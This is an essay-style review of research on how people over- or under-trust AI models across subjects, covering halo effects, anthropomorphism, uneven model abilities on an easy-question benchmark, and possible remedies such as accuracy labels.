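Participants expected problems that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' estimates of another person's chance of solving it were 6.5 points lower, and their estimates for ChatGPT were 3.2 points lower. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

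*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar pattern in predictions about GPT-4o's decisions. On average, the predictions were closer to people's choices than to the model's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers resemble people's, researchers, too, may expect its performance to generalise to related tasks as a person's would.

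Projecting human abilities onto a model can also make people trust it too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real failures by a parenting-advice chatbot. The answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than a comparison of baby food brands. The less understandable mistakes reduced trust 75% more, and 39% of the parents who saw them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. Yet parents had rated a large majority of this chatbot's answers as highly useful.

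A more recent experiment casts some doubt on how much this affects behaviour. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 US adults watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

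The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did slightly lower participants' opinion of how useful AI is, so they may affect people's stated opinions more than their bids.

The bids also varied surprisingly little with the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool's success rate to stay the same and cared only about average winnings would bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents. The small variation in bids fits the slow adjustment that Biswas and colleagues measured, although success here also depended on how well participants wrote their own prompts.

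The mathematics and diagram experiments use easy and hard tasks within a single subject, so they do not measure whether trust carries over between subjects. They do suggest why such trust might be misplaced. If people think of a model as a person, they will expect it to have a person's mix of strengths.

Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. The consultants may have misjudged this because GPT-4 had done other tasks well, which would be a halo effect, or because its answer to the task itself was convincing.

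### Uneven ability in current models

The real models in these experiments are now old. Newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes, but their abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions cover 136 problems, each in four variants.

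The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in total. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. The results for individual models show how much this varied by type of question:

| Share of groups with all 16 answers right | Mathematics and symbols | Reasoning and language | Position and space | Vision |
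|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 37.8% | 31.0% | 26.1% |

Someone who judged Gemini 4 Carbon's reliability with pictures by its work on mathematics and symbols would overestimate it by nearly 28 percentage points. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the overestimate would be 8 points.

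People showed the opposite pattern, doing worst on mathematics and symbols (76%) and best on vision (84%), while the models averaged 98% and 83% on the same two. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but found counting objects in a picture easy, which the models often got wrong. Only the order of the categories is comparable, because people answered a larger set of candidate questions than the models did.

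Success on a nearly identical question is also a weak guide. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times out of four. If its failures on the four variants were unrelated, it would get through a whole group with a probability of

$$0.938^4 \approx 0.774$$

The actual figure was 80.5%, only slightly higher. So a user who saw the model get one variant right would learn little about the other three beyond what its overall accuracy indicates.

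Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these results do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also do not show that people are more reliable. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models on a single try, and nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers. The exam also covers perception and reasoning more than knowledge, so the gap between US and Ethiopian culture mentioned in the first section is a clearer example for factual questions.

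### Trust in general, and trust in medical advice

Many studies of trust in chatbots cannot detect a halo effect across subjects because they do not follow the same person from one subject to another. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (April 2026) prompted chatbots to act with different levels of competence and warmth. Among the 58 participants in this part of the study, going from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6.

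The effect of warmth resembles the one Nisbett and Wilson found, since friendliness made people rate a different quality more highly. But each participant discussed only one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, so the experiment measured trust within a single topic.

De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the United States for *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* and found that those who had used language models trusted them more than those who had not. Good experiences may have built that trust, or trusting people may have been more willing to try the models. The questions were about language models as a whole, so the answers cannot show whether trust had spread from one subject to another.

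Other surveys suggest that people trust AI more on some subjects than on others. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Angrisani, 2025), a US survey experiment with 1,491 people, found that people trusted advances in AI less than other scientific advances, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in personal relationships. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) also found that people trusted AI more for insurance and healthcare than for relationships. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) concludes that "trust in AI" is not a single thing.

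These differences are compatible with a halo effect. A person could trust AI more on medicine than on relationships and still come to trust it more on both after it helped them with a spreadsheet. Neither survey tested whether this happens, so the relatively high trust in medical AI is not evidence that success on other subjects made people trust its medical advice.

Knowing the subject may offer some protection. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) found that people with more domain knowledge saw more risk in a decision-support AI, and that human-like features had less effect on their trust. If domain knowledge also reduces the effect of a chatbot's earlier successes on trust, the halo effect would be strongest on the subjects users know least about, where they are also least able to notice a mistake.

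### From search engines to AI answers

Trust could also pass from one product to another. Augenstein and colleagues argue that people have come to expect accuracy from search engines and may expect the same of a chatbot built into one. This is plausible, especially now that AI answers appear above ordinary search results, but they did not test it. The prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case may have found it in such an answer, though we cannot tell from one incident why someone trusted what they read.

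Researchers could test for the halo effect by showing people the same answers, half of them wrong, under the name of either a familiar search engine or an unknown company. If people accepted more wrong answers under the familiar name, they would be carrying over their trust in the search engine. The answers would have to look identical and arrive equally fast, because other features also affect trust. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction* lists a professional tone, quick responses and the mere presence of citations among the features that lead users to mistake competence for reliability.

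### Remedies

Making a model seem less human had a fairly large effect in one small experiment. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 mathematics problems to a person or an AI and see whether each choice succeeded. The person was right 78% of the time on problems that are easy for people and 23% of the time on hard ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the hard problems.

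For some participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For others, the researchers called it a "black box" and removed the human touches. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind:

| Final choice | Human-like AI | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

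Giving everything to the AI was a small mistake, since it would yield about 13 correct answers out of 20 instead of 14. The same mistake could matter more where the gap in ability is wider. Describing an AI differently may not be enough to change how much people trust it, because Guidi and colleagues found that short descriptions had little effect. The participants in the mathematics experiment also had 60 chances to learn from results.

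A more direct remedy would be to show users a model's accuracy on each subject. Biswas and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but much less once they saw how accurate it actually was. An accuracy label might therefore help most when someone starts on a new subject and has not yet seen how well the model does on it. But people might also treat their experience with another subject as better evidence than the label. Repeating the three-task experiment with an accuracy label at the start of each task would show whether the label reduces the transfer of trust between subjects.

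Someone would have to measure those accuracies, because models estimate their own poorly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident about which tasks they could solve. After repeated failures, some models, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident, but all of them were still overconfident.

General education about AI may not help much either. In the three-task experiment, people with higher AI literacy began with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people working with AI thought they had answered about 17 of 20 questions correctly, when they had averaged about 13. Those with a better technical understanding of AI judged their own performance less accurately. However, that study measured self-assessment,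 not whether trust carries over from one subject to another.

Users can also test a chatbot on the new subject by asking questions they already know the answers to. This probably takes more questions than most people expect. A chatbot that is right 74% of the time will get ten in a row right about 5% of the time, so a perfect score out of ten is weak evidence of high accuracy. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a similar chance of getting thirty in a row right. The test questions should also be about as obscure as the real ones, since a chatbot that gives the right date for a famous cathedral may still guess the date of a small lighthouse.
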